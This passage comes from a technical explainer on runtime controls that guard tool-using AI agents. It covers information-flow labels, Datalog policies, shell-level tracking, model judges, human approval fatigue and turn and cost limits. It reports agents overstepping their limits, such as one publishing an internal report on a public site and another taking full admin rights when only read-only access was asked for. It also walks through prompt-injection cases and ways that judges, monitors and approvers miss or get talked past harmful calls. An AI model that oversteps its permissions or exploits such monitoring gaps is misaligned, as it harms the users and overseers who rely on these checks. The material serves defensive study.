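Sapien slightly reduced the number of tasks that agents completed. On AgentDojo, agents with Sapien completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than unrestricted agents. On 20 Toolathlon tasks, four models together succeeded in 43 of 80 runs with a policy and 45 without one. Some failures happened because the policy's author had never seen the data. For example, one policy required "London Luxury Hotel", but the hotel's name in the database was "London Luxury". Sapien had a larger effect on time. The average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds instead of 548, and writing the policy took most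 of the extra time.

### Labels that travel with the data

Sapien's policies track which calls the agent has made and what they returned. Information-flow control instead attaches a label to each piece of data and carries it over to everything derived from that data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, an agent planner built on this idea. Each FIDES label has an integrity part, which marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality part, which lists who may read it.

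Call the double-charged customer Ana, and suppose the agent also looks up another customer, Ben. Ana and the support staff may read Ana's record, and Ben and the support staff may read Ben's. Text derived from both records gets the intersection of the two lists:

{Ana, staff} ∩ {Ben, staff} = {staff}

The agent can post such text in the staff channel but can't email it to either customer. This gives the same result for emails as the improved rule above, and it also covers Slack. Integrity labels combine in a similar way, so anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data is untrusted.

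Before each call, the planning loop checks the labels against a policy. Costa and colleagues give two basic rules. The first permits a consequential action only if no untrusted data influenced the decision to take it. The second permits a message only if every recipient may read everything in it. A developer can require either rule or both.

The first rule would stop the support agent from doing its job. Ana's message is untrusted because anyone can write to the help desk. Once the message enters the model's context (all the text the model reads), every later decision counts as untrusted, including the decision to send her invoice.

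FIDES avoids this by hiding data from the planner. If a tool result has a more restrictive label than the current context, FIDES stores the result in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents. For example, it can fetch Ana's message and then post "message 1" to the staff channel. The planner chooses to post the message before any untrusted text could affect that choice.

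When the planner needs information from the hidden text, it can query a second, quarantined model that has no tools. The planner can limit the answer to a fixed set of values, such as "refund", "invoice" or "other", and the label records this limit. A policy can then accept the answer even though it came from untrusted text. A malicious message could still make the quarantined model choose the wrong category, but it couldn't give the planner an address or a new instruction.

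Simon Willison proposed this arrangement, the Dual LLM pattern, in 2023. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), FIDES implements it, and so does CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues published earlier in 2025. CaMeL plans first and then executes the plan, while FIDES chooses each step as it goes. Tiffany and colleagues describe CaMeL's policies as fixed control-flow graphs that carry out the task themselves, which limits them to single-turn tasks.

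Costa and colleagues report that FIDES, with suitable policies, stopped every injection attack in AgentDojo. Practical attacks still worked without the policy checks, so hiding data alone was not enough. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. With the checks off, FIDES's added mechanisms reduced task success by 6.3%.

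Later work has applied the same labels to systems with several agents, and then to the shell. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* also keeps the earlier systems' assumption that the planner's model and the tools' code are trustworthy. This is a limitation because the first rule does not block a bad decision that the planner makes without any untrusted text in its context.

### FORGE follows influence between agents

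Suppose the company splits its support agent in two. A billing agent reads Ana's record and sends a summary to a reply agent, which writes the emails. The reply agent never calls read_database, so a two-state rule that tracks only that agent stays in the "clean" state.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, address this with FORGE. It records messages, tool calls and tool results as events in a graph, with a link wherever an earlier event may have influenced a later one. Developers write their rules in Datalog, a logic language that derives new facts from recorded ones. A version of the two-state rule needs three lines:

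```
exposed(E) :- customer_record(E).
exposed(E) :- depends_on(E, Earlier), exposed(Earlier).
deny(A)    :- outside_message(A), exposed(A).
```

The first line marks each customer record as exposed. The second marks any event that depends on an exposed one. Because the second line refers to itself, the mark passes through chains of any length. Here it passes from the record to the billing agent's summary and then to the reply agent's email, which the third line denies.

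FORGE's links show what may have influenced an event. When a model writes a message, FORGE links that message to everything in the history the model received. For a single agent with one growing history, the rule above is therefore about as coarse as the two-state machine and would also block Ana's invoice. The graph is more useful when agents have separate histories, or when a rule depends on where a particular argument came from.

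Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that an action never runs if the policy denies it, provided that every relevant action passes through the monitor and the recorded facts are accurate. Code that writes directly to a network socket breaks the first condition, because FORGE monitors actions only at the points where its developers have connected it.

Palumbo and colleagues tested the system on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The runs below also repeated the user's request to the agent after each batch of tool results, which is itself a mild defence.

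| Added control | Attack success | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| List of tools chosen for the task | 3.1% | 73.4% |
| FORGE with the FIDES policy | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| FORGE with provenance rules | 0.9% | 62.5% |

The provenance rules check whether the user asked for an action's effect and whether its target came from an acceptable source. They can therefore permit an action after the agent has read untrusted text, whereas the FIDES policy would block it. The FIDES row probably understates what FIDES can do, because the test used AgentDojo's standard agent instead of the FIDES planner, which hides untrusted data.

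The simple tool list prevented most of the attacks but lowered task success by about 10 percentage points. The provenance rules lowered task success by a further 11 points and attack success by another 2.2. Whether the provenance rules are worthwhile depends on how much harm a successful attack would do and whether attackers can reach their goals with the tools on the list, as they often could in Toolathlon.

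FORGE interfered far less with the agents' work in a test with several agents. The agents looked for links between drugs and health outcomes, and each agent session needed a supervisor's approval before it could query the US drug-label database. The agents made 40 unapproved queries in 15 runs without FORGE and none with it, and they got the right answer in every run either way. With FORGE, the average run took 67 seconds instead of 59, because blocked agents had to request approval and try again. This rule was easier to satisfy than AgentDojo's, since a blocked agent always had a permitted way to continue.

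### What a shell command hides

All these rules depend on knowing what an action does. A call to send_email includes the recipient and text, but a shell command may show almost nothing about its effects, because it can start a script that reads any number of files and opens network connections.

Even a simple command can have different effects at different times. In an example from *Tether*, an agent uploads a harmless report to a website, copies a confidential inventory over the report, and uploads the report again. The two upload commands are identical, but only the second leaks the inventory. A rule that examines only the text of the command has to allow both or deny both. Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with a tool that runs arbitrary Python, and they disabled such a tool for every agent in their Toolathlon tests.

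Tether, which Google researchers published in November 2026, runs each command before deciding whether to accept it. The command runs in a temporary layer over the file system, where it can change files without affecting the real ones. A local proxy holds its network requests. Tether records the command's system calls (its requests to the operating system to open files, write data and so on) and infers simpler actions from them, such as "copy" and "upload". It uses these actions to update a label on each file. In the example, the copy makes the report confidential, so Tether allows the first upload and denies the second. If the policy permits everything the command did, Tether applies the changes to the real files. Otherwise it discards them.

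System calls show which files a program read and wrote, but not how it used the contents. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second as possibly containing data from the first. This avoids missed leaks but causes false alarms. For example, a recursive text search opens every file in a folder, including secret ones, so Tether treats the agent as having read them all.

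The proofs in *Tether* are stronger than those for Sapien or FORGE. *Tether* uses Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that adding permissive rules cannot override a denial and that the order of the rules doesn't matter. It also proves seven properties of the policy tested, including that if the agent's context contains no data labelled secret at the start, none ever enters it, however long the run.

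These proofs apply to the actions Tether infers from system calls. No proof shows that it infers them correctly, and early versions sometimes didn't. The developers tested Tether with an adversarial agent, whose success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions as they fixed the gaps it found. One gap involved hard links, which let a single file have several names.

In tests on recorded runs of coding agents, Tether blocked all 344 attacks that it was designed to cover. It also blocked at least one action in 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). Fifty of those runs included edits to protected files that the task hadn't asked for, so many of the blocks were arguably correct. Replaying a recording can't show whether a live agent would have found another way to finish, so *Tether* doesn't report how much the blocks would reduce task success. The researchers refined their policy on runs from the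 same benchmarks, so both results are probably better than they would be on new tasks.

The tests excluded runs with background processes or database queries, which Tether can block but can't yet track in detail. Tether also couldn't stop attacks that broke no rule about data flow, such as inserting malicious code into a file the agent was allowed to edit.

*Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) similarly applies FIDES-style labels to the shell. It stores each label with its file, so the label survives when the agent starts a new session. When a command would break the policy, Flowsh requests approval, whereas Tether denies the command. The researchers compared Flowsh with a permissive sandbox that requested approval whenever it couldn't guarantee safety. On 17 office-style tasks, Flowsh needed 1.2 approvals per completed task, compared with 6.7 for the sandbox. Task completion was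 88.2% with Flowsh and 96.1% with the sandbox.

Without anyone to approve exceptions, Flowsh blocked all 40 attacks but completed only 58.8% of the office tasks. Agents completed all 18 runs that used only trusted data and all six that used untrusted but public data, but only six of the 27 that combined untrusted and confidential data. The support agent's tasks always fall in that last group, because it reads messages from strangers and has access to customers' accounts. For an agent like this, labels mostly identify when someone has to decide whether to approve an exception.

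### What a monitor can learn from one run

A monitor that watches a single run and stops it when it is about to break a rule cannot enforce every rule, however much it remembers. Fred Schneider showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. A rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it does so at some finite point, after which nothing can repair the violation.

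If a run breaks the rule, the monitor has to stop it after a finite number of steps, based only on what has happened so far. If an acceptable run could begin with the same steps, the monitor would stop that run too. So if the monitor stops every bad run and no good ones, each bad run must have a finite beginning that no good run shares.

The two-state rule is a safety property because a run breaks it at the first outside message after a read, and no later action can take the message back. Schneider called state machines that encode such rules security automata. A monitor can enforce the rule only if it sees the reads and outside messages, which it may miss when they happen inside a shell.

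Suppose a rule requires the support agent to eventually report a billing fault to staff. If the agent finds the fault and makes 50 calls without reporting it, it hasn't broken the rule, because it could still report the fault on call 51. No number of calls without a report can prove a violation, and stopping the run would only guarantee that the report never comes. Computer scientists call this kind of requirement a liveness property. A deadline, such as "within 20 calls", turns it into a safety property. Sapien can't prevent this kind of failure either, because an injected message that persuades an agent to give up produces no forbidden call to block.

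A monitor can't determine from a single run whether an agent has followed the rule that outputs must not depend on secrets, which security researchers call non-interference. Suppose a stranger asks the support agent whether Ben is a customer. The agent looks him up and replies, "I can't discuss that." This reveals nothing if the agent would have given the same reply had Ben not been in the database. But if it would have replied "We have no such customer", the refusal reveals that Ben is a customer. The monitor sees the same lookup and refusal in both cases, so to distinguish them it would need to compare this run with one in which the database was different.

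A monitor can enforce a stricter rule instead, such as denying every outside message after a read. Costa and colleagues considered this too restrictive and chose a weaker guarantee called explicit secrecy. It requires that if the agent makes the same sequence of calls with different secrets, the data that reaches public places stays the same. An observer may still learn something about the secrets from the agent's choice of calls.

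Schneider's monitors can only stop a run. Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker later studied monitors they called edit automata, which can also remove or insert actions. The engines in this section do a simple form of editing, because they drop a denied call and let the agent continue.

Edit automata can enforce some rules that are not safety properties. Suppose that whenever the support agent emails a customer to promise a refund, it must also alert staff on Slack. After the email is sent, the run violates the rule until the agent sends the alert. If a monitor can only stop runs, stopping at that point leaves the customer with a promise that staff don't know about, and letting the run continue risks the alert never being sent. An edit automaton can hold the email until the agent proposes the alert and then send both, or send neither if the agent never proposes it. It can also write the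 alert itself.

Flowsh and Tether similarly hold a command's file changes and apply either all of them or none. This works only for actions that can wait. A script that downloads a page needs the reply before it can continue, so Flowsh has to decide on each network request while the command is running, without information about what the command will do next.

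## Checks by a model judge or a human approver

Suppose the support agent emails Ana her corrected invoice and adds that two of her earlier cards were declined and that an employee once noted she was rude on the phone. All the rules described so far would allow the email, because it goes to the right address and every fact in it comes from her own record. The company's real rule is "send only what the customer needs", but nobody can write that as an exact condition on the fields of a tool call, because whether the email follows it depends on what Ana asked and what the sentences mean.

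Developers can make parts of such a rule exact, for instance by keeping staff notes out of the results of read_database. The rest requires judgement, as do rules like "promise nothing the company may not deliver" and "delete only what the user meant to delete". Toolkits either use a model judge, a language model that decides whether a proposed action breaks a rule, or stop and ask a person. In Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, a judge's finding can be included as an annotation, and the verdict "escalate" refers the action to a person.

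### Google's rules in plain English

Google's semantic governance policies, which were in preview in November 2026, let an administrator write rules for an agent in ordinary English. Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview* describes a gateway that holds each response from the agent's model and sends any proposed tool calls to a model judge, along with the user's prompt, the rules, the list of tools and the chat history. The judge returns "allow" or "deny" with a written reason. A call must match what the user asked for and comply with the rules. If it fails either check, the gateway replaces it with a denial message, so the agent's own software never receives the call.

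*Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) retells Google's example of a finance agent whose only rule keeps unreleased quarterly results inside the company. The judge allows an email to the controller and denies one to an outside investor. Then the agent reads a planning document that contains a hidden instruction to delete some drafts. The judge denies the deletion because the user never asked for it, even though the administrator had written no rule about deletions. This is the main argument for a model judge, which can stop an action that no rule writer foresaw.

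The check on the user's request assumes that the user is trustworthy. The support agent's users are strangers, so a fraudulent refund matches the request and only the company's rules can stop it. A check against those rules can also rely on unverified claims. In an example from Google Cloud's *Best practices*, a marketing campaign needs a manager's approval. The user writes that a vice president has approved the budget, and the judge allows the campaign. The judge has confirmed only that the conversation mentions an approval, not that the vice president gave one. A rule that looked up the approval in the finance system would avoid this weakness.

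Text that the agent has read may also influence the judge. The judge receives the chat history as input, and Google doesn't describe any step that removes tool results from it.

Google gives no error rates for the judge. It warns that verdicts may vary and recommends a dry run, in which the judge logs its verdicts without blocking anything. The sample configuration in Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* sets the gateway to fail closed. The guide also requires the agent to call its model with streaming off, because the judge doesn't evaluate responses delivered piece by piece.

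Google Cloud advises against words such as "reasonable" and "too expensive" in rules for a model judge, because a language model does better with specific numbers. But an exact rule can enforce a $50 limit without a model, so the judge is most needed for vaguer rules, where it is least reliable. "Send only what the customer needs" would be too vague, and a better rule might allow the invoice, the amount and an apology, and forbid staff notes and past payment problems. The judge would still have to recognise a staff note that the agent had reworded.

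### Hiding the agent's reading from the judge

In the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a model judge replaces most requests for the user's approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the judge receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes tool results, where injected instructions usually arrive, and the agent's prose, which might contain a persuasive excuse for a bad action. If a web page contains instructions to send passwords to an outside address, the judge receives the tool call that would send them but not the page.

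The filter removes the agent's prose and the tool results, which can contain useful evidence. When the agent cancels "job abc123", for example, the judge can't check whether the agent found that job in a list or made up the name. Anthropic accepted this loss partly because including the prose and tool results made the judge worse at catching overeager actions, meaning those that go beyond what the user authorised. The same filter would protect the support agent less well, because an attacker's text can reach that agent as the user's message.

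The judge works in two stages. A fast filter flags anything suspicious, and then a slower check reasons about the flagged calls.

| | Harmless calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but also releases some calls the filter had correctly flagged. The 17% comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

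Anthropic has since strengthened the judge. In tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the judge missed 7% of synthetic attacks, down from 12%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) also reports three actions that the judge stopped inside the company. In one, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, so the agent tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another, an agent asked to set up read-only access to billing chose a role with full administrative control. A developer could have written an exact rule against either action, but only by anticipating it.

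Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each in July. No attempt succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded on average against Claude models with no permission checks, so this result is weak evidence that the judge helps. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which OpenAI has since updated.

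### ActGov asks the model only for facts

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the model a smaller role. Fixed rules decide whether a call may run, based on a set of facts. Ordinary code establishes most of these facts, such as whether a tool sends data out or whether the task permits it. The model establishes only the few that require reading text, and it must choose from a fixed set of values. For the source of an email address, the values include "explicit user target", "untrusted injected content", "model generated" and "unknown".

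Injected text can still reach this model, because the model has to read the context to classify it. The text can't make the model issue a permission, but it could make the model choose the wrong value, which would lead a fixed rule to the wrong verdict. Zhang and colleagues report no attack written specifically to cause such errors. A language model also drafts the rules in advance, and an automated solver searches every combination of facts for one that would violate a stated security requirement. Like Tether's proofs, this search checks the rules but not whether the facts are accurate.

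ActGov could enforce "send only what the customer needs" if someone added a fact such as "contains unrelated material", but the whole judgement would then depend on one answer from the model again. One of ActGov's existing facts already works this way, classifying a calendar entry's content as related to the task, unrelated, or resembling an injection.

On AgentDojo, ActGov reduced the attack success rate from 3–7%, depending on the model, to zero. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of more open-ended tasks in which the agent must follow some instructions from third parties, it reduced the rate from 4–11% to at most 0.7%. The share of tasks completed fell by 0 to 17 percentage points.

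The rules behind these results were refined on other cases from the same benchmark. When the researchers applied the AgentDojo rules to AgentDyn, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 10% of its tasks, compared with 76.7% without ActGov. Some rules cover very specific questions, such as whether the agent may check a bank balance before paying a bill, so the poor transfer is unsurprising. A company would need to develop rules from its own tasks and revise them as those tasks changed.

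### A gate that sends calls back for revision

*Think Before You Act* (October 2026) combines a judge with code. A language model first converts a company's policy into yes/no questions, a rule for combining the answers, and code that checks facts in the records. For an airline, the code might calculate how many hours ago a customer booked, while one question might be whether she requested a cancellation or only inquired about one.

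The judge reads the policy, the conversation, the tool results and the proposed call. It returns a probability for each answer and writes no text. The gate treats an answer as "no" only if the judge gives "yes" a probability of 5% or less. Injected text in a tool result could shift these probabilities, but the experiments don't show by how much because they measured ordinary mistakes, not attacks.

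If the gate finds a problem with a call that changes records, it discards the call and sends the agent the reason. After two rejections, it runs the next proposal without checking it. This limit prevents endless rejection, but it also means the gate can't guarantee that it will block every forbidden change. A company that needs that guarantee would have to deny the next proposal or refer it to a person instead.

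The researchers separated the effects of the parts on the same airline benchmark that Reddy and colleagues used, with GPT-4.1 as the agent:

| Check before each change | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Every change sent back once, whether right or wrong | 50.0% |
| Judge's questions only | 57.1% |
| Code only | 68.0% |
| Code and judge | 72.0% |

Each row is a single run of a 50-task benchmark, so the difference between the last two rows is about two tasks. Most of the gain came from the code, which is consistent with the success of Reddy and colleagues' hand-written gates. With another agent, gpt-oss-120b, sending changes back regardless of merit helped as much as the full gate. The gate also raised success on telephone-support tasks for all eight agents tested, but that gain disappeared in a further test where a different model played the customer.

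The researchers also replayed 260 airline calls that they already knew to be correct or incorrect. The judge caught 32 of the 101 incorrect calls and wrongly flagged two of the 159 correct ones. In 42 of the incorrect calls, none of the model-written questions covered the mistake, because the questions came from the airline's policy and the mistake concerned what the customer wanted. Rules written by people can have the same gap.

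### Small error rates over many calls

Imagine a judge that catches 95% of harmful calls and wrongly blocks 2% of harmless ones. These figures are only an illustration. If an agent makes 10,000 calls and 10 of them are harmful, the judge stops nine or ten of the harmful calls:

10 × 0.95 = 9.5

It also stops about 200 harmless ones:

9,990 × 0.02 ≈ 200

Only about one denial in 22 is correct, so reviewers will mostly see false alarms and may start overriding denials without much thought. At the rates in Anthropic's first report, the same 10,000 calls would produce about 40 false alarms, and the judge would stop about eight of the 10 harmful calls.

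The 5% miss rate matters more when someone keeps trying. If misses were independent, the chance that at least one of 20 harmful attempts gets through would be:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

As with repeated prompt injections, the attempts are not really independent, because a judge will usually give similar verdicts on similar calls. Repeating a blocked call may therefore achieve little, and a call that got through once will probably get through again. Denials can also help an attacker choose the next attempt. Google lets administrators replace the judge's reason with a fixed message to users, which reveals less.

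### What a human approver sees

A human approver can use information that is not in the conversation. Before the support agent deletes an attachment, an employee might remember that the customer has a legal dispute with the company, or call the customer to ask. But approval requests often give the approver very little information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most requests in commercial products show one raw command on a single line, and some refer only to "this action".

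An approver can see the full command and still not know what it will do. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows any code in that file to run. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request did not make the command's effects clear.

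### Approval fatigue

Anthropic tested how well people review commands by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while the model judge blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

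The judge allowed only six of the 143 commands that testers rejected, so requiring approval from both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic sells the product that did better in this comparison, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Still, real users of Claude Code approve 97% of individual requests, but they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. This suggests that people pay attention when a request is rare and describes something they care about.

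In a small study in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 participants said they read approval requests carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) therefore warns toolkit makers not to treat repeated approvals as a sign of what users want. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) finds that when commercial agents offer an alternative to approval requests, it is often only a model judge that users have little control over.

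Splitting a goal into small steps also makes human approval less effective. An employee might approve a search for overdue accounts, then the creation of a spreadsheet, and then an upload to a folder. Each request looks reasonable, but if a partner company can read the folder, the three steps together leak customer data. In June 2026, Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* reported that human approval was the safeguard the company's testers bypassed most consistently during a year of exercises against deployed agents.

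### Making approval worth asking for

The most direct improvement is to ask the approver less often. Exact rules can decide the clear cases, and a sandbox, which limits what a command can reach, can make many other actions safe enough to run without approval. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security*, Anthropic's sandbox reduced approval requests in Claude Code by 84%, but this approach is only as safe as the sandbox's configuration. Microsoft recommends stricter approval for actions that are hard to reverse or could do widespread damage. It also recommends monitoring how often an agent asks for approval, because a burst of requests can wear down the approver.

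The request should show the exact tool and arguments, taken by the toolkit from the call itself, because the agent's own summary may be wrong or an attacker may have influenced it. For an email, the approver needs the full address, the body and any attachments. If one call would do several things, the request should list them separately. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests also showing whether the user could undo the action. For split goals, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) presents a screen that links the proposed action to earlier ones and shows their combined consequence. In the spreadsheet example, the last request would then show that the upload gives a partner company the names of customers who owe money.

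An approval should also apply to only one call. The toolkit can store the tool's name and arguments with the approval, run exactly that call, then discard the approval. If the agent changes the recipient or adds an attachment, it has to ask again. "Always Allow" instead turns one decision into a standing rule, often a very broad one. About half of Claude Code's active command-line users have written rules that approve some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules cover every program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a compromise in which "Always Allow" covers only calls within a defined boundary, such as a particular resource, and the toolkit asks again for any call outside it.

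Approving each call separately produces the most approval requests, so it suits actions that are rare and hard to undo. The support agent may send hundreds of emails a day, and an employee asked to approve each one would soon stop reading them. An exact rule can check the recipient and a model judge can screen the text, so the employee only has to approve the few deletions.

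## Limits on turns, money and time

An employee who approves only deletions would never be asked about the forty copies of Ana's invoice, and a model judge would probably allow each copy. Hard limits can stop the agent because they count what the run has already done.

### Why an agent keeps going

Programmers usually write the condition that ends a loop, but an agent's loop ends when the model stops requesting tools. According to OpenAI's *Running agents*, a guide to its agent kit, the final text must also be of the expected type. The model chooses each step based on a history that includes earlier results, so an inconclusive result tends to lead to another call.

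PolicyLayer's *Runaway Tool Loops*, from a company that sells controls on tool calls, describes some common loops. An agent with a vague goal may never get a result that clearly meets it. Two agents can keep each other working, for instance when one writes a report and the other always requests another revision. An agent can also retry a failing tool endlessly.

Retries multiply when more than one layer of software makes them. LangChain offers middleware that retries a failed tool call up to twice and then, by default, passes the error to the model. If the model repeats the call after each error, ten calls from the model become 30 requests to the mail system.

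### Why long runs cost so much

A model has no memory between calls, so the toolkit normally resends the whole history every time. Suppose each turn adds 2,000 tokens. The model reads 2,000 tokens on the first turn, 4,000 on the second, and 2,000*n* on turn *n*. Over the whole run it reads:

2,000 × *n*(*n* + 1) / 2

That comes to about 2.6 million input tokens for 50 turns and about 10 million for 100, so doubling the number of turns roughly quadruples the input. At an assumed price of $2 per million tokens, the input would cost about $5 for 50 turns and $20 for 100.

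Real bills grow more slowly. Anthropic's kit caches the parts of the prompt that stay the same, which makes them cheaper to read again. When the history approaches the model's maximum length, the kit replaces older messages with a summary. This limits how much the model reads per turn, but the summary may leave out early instructions, such as "give up after two failed attempts".

Because of this growth, doubling a token limit so that an agent can finish longer jobs may help less than a developer expects. In the example, a limit of one million input tokens covers 31 turns, and a limit of two million covers only 44.

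### What each toolkit counts

Most of these limits are off until a developer turns them on. Without a limit, Anthropic's kit runs the loop until the model finishes, although the company calls a budget "a good default for production agents". The agent software described in Docker's *Budget* can limit money, tokens and time, but sets none of these limits by default. Strands Agents' *strands.types.agent* describes optional caps on turns and tokens.

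OpenAI's kit has a default limit of 10 turns, according to Tessl's reference for the kit. LangGraph, LangChain's framework for building an agent as a graph of steps, also has a default limit, which is 25 "super-steps" in the JavaScript version. CrewAI, a framework for teams of agents, caps iterations with max_iter.

| Toolkit | What it counts | Default | When it checks | When the count restarts |
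|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, turns | Passes through the loop | No limit | Each turn | For a message still queued when the limit is reached |
| Anthropic, money | Cost of model responses | No limit | After each response | When the user clears the conversation |
| OpenAI | Turns | 10 | Each turn | Each run |
| LangGraph (JavaScript) | Super-steps | 25 | After each super-step | Each run |
| LangChain call limits | Model calls or tool calls | No limit | Before each call | Each run or each conversation |
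| Strands Agents | Turns or tokens | No limit | Start of each turn | Each invocation |
| Docker | Money, tokens or working time | No limit | Between turns | Each session |

A LangGraph super-step is one tick of the scheduler that runs the graph. It can contain any number of parallel tool calls, which confuses people. In the LangChain forum post *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, nirgi described a run that made 17 model calls and 60 tool calls without reaching its `recursionLimit` of 50. A reply explained that the run used only about 34 super-steps: one to start, 17 for the model calls and 16 for the rounds of tool calls between them.

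By the same arithmetic, a limit of 50 allows 25 model calls. But some middleware runs as separate steps that also count toward the limit. With one such step before each model call and another after it, the same limit allows only 12 calls. A developer who adds a safety check this way could make long jobs fail without changing any limit. The reply recommends limiting model calls and tool calls directly, and setting the super-step limit much higher as a backstop.

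The right turn limit depends on the job. Narrative, a data company, suggests three rounds of model calls for trivial prompts and says that research tasks with several steps often need 8 to 15. A company with logs can choose a better limit by checking how many turns its successful runs took. If nearly all the support agent's tickets take fewer than eight turns, a cap of 15 would rarely interrupt good work. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens and the model rereads the whole history every turn, a stuck run would read 240,000 tokens before the cap stopped it, about a fortieth of what it would read in 100 turns.

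### Why a run can exceed its budget

Software can enforce a limit on calls exactly. LangChain's middleware checks the number of model calls before it sends the next request, so a limit of ten allows no more than ten calls. A spending limit is harder to enforce because the cost of a response isn't known until it arrives. Anthropic's toolkit calculates the cost from the token usage returned with each response, so it can detect that spending has crossed the cap only after the response that crossed it.

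Suppose the cap is $5.00 and the run has spent $4.95. The main agent calls its model once more while three sub-agents, which it started to handle parts of the task, work in the background. The response costs $0.40 and takes the total to $5.35. The kit now stops the sub-agents, but each one spends another $0.30 before it stops:

$4.95 + $0.40 + 3 × $0.30 = $6.25

The run has cost 25% more than its cap. Anthropic advises developers to leave headroom for this. If a response can cost at most $0.40 and a stopping sub-agent at most $0.30, the overshoot can't exceed $1.30, so a company with a firm maximum of $5.00 should set the cap at $3.70.

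PolicyLayer recommends reserving the cost before each call instead. The toolkit would calculate the most the next call could cost, using the length of the input and a maximum length for the response, and refuse the call if the total might exceed the budget. In the example, it would refuse the $0.40 response at $4.95. But most responses are shorter than the maximum, so runs would often end with money left over. If sub-agents share the budget, the toolkit also has to hold each reservation until the call's actual cost is available, or two sub-agents could reserve the same money.

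An agent can overshoot a cap with its actions as well as its spending. Strands Agents checks its caps at the start of each turn, after every tool call from the previous turn has finished. This keeps the history in a state from which the agent can resume, but a delete_file call in the last turn before the check will still run.

Docker's time limit counts only the time agents spend working, so a session doesn't expire while the user is away. Docker checks this limit only between turns and doesn't interrupt a call that has started. If the mail system accepts a connection and never replies, the turn doesn't end and Docker doesn't check the limit. A timeout on the individual call can end such a call. OpenAI's kit offers one for tools, and LangGraph added one for single steps in May 2026, according to *LangGraph 1.2 Deep Dive*.

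A timeout means only that no answer came in time. If the mail system has already sent the invoice, a short timeout with automatic retries could produce the forty copies that the limits are meant to prevent.

### What happens to the unfinished job

When a run exceeds its turn limit, OpenAI's kit raises an error, or returns a message if the developer has supplied one. LangGraph also raises an error, and the application can lose the partial results unless it saved them during the run. Docker ends the run with a message naming the setting responsible and doesn't offer to continue.

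These limits stop a run without undoing what the agent has already done. The support agent can reach a limit after it has promised a refund but before it has alerted staff. The application should therefore treat any run that ends at a limit as an open ticket and pass it to an employee with a list of completed actions.

### Costs and loops outside the count

A money cap may not count everything the agent spends. Anthropic's cost figure comes from token usage, so it doesn't include what outside services charge for tool calls. Docker counts only models it has prices for. A self-hosted model adds nothing to the total unless the developer enters a price, though Docker displays a warning.

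A spending cap can miss harmful actions that cost little. Forty short calls to send_email might cost less than a dollar in tokens, so a $5.00 cap wouldn't stop them. The company could also limit that tool, for example by using LangChain's middleware to allow two emails per run. By default, the middleware blocks the third email, returns an error to the model and lets the run continue. The model might then keep trying to send the email, so the run also needs a limit on model calls.

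Docker points out that if each sub-agent had its own allowance, a run could spend its maximum cost *N* times over by starting *N* sub-agents. Docker's agents therefore share a budget when they use the same named one. Anthropic's kit also counts sub-agents' spending towards the cap, and it blocks new ones once the cap is reached. In Strands, each cap covers a single invocation of an agent, so a sub-agent that a tool invokes separately would presumably need its own caps.

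A per-run limit resets with every message, because each message starts a new run. If LangChain's limit is 15 model calls per run, a customer who sends 30 messages can cause 450 calls. Setting the limit per conversation prevents this, but the application then has to store the count between messages.

A per-run cap does not limit the total cost of many runs. The support agent starts a new run for each ticket, so each ticket has its own $5.00 cap. On a day with 10,000 tickets, the agent could spend up to $50,000 without exceeding any cap.

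A loop can also span separate runs of a help desk agent. Suppose a customer's mailbox automatically replies to every message, and each reply opens a new ticket. The agent answers the ticket, the mailbox replies, and another run begins. Each run takes three turns and costs a few cents, so none comes near a limit.

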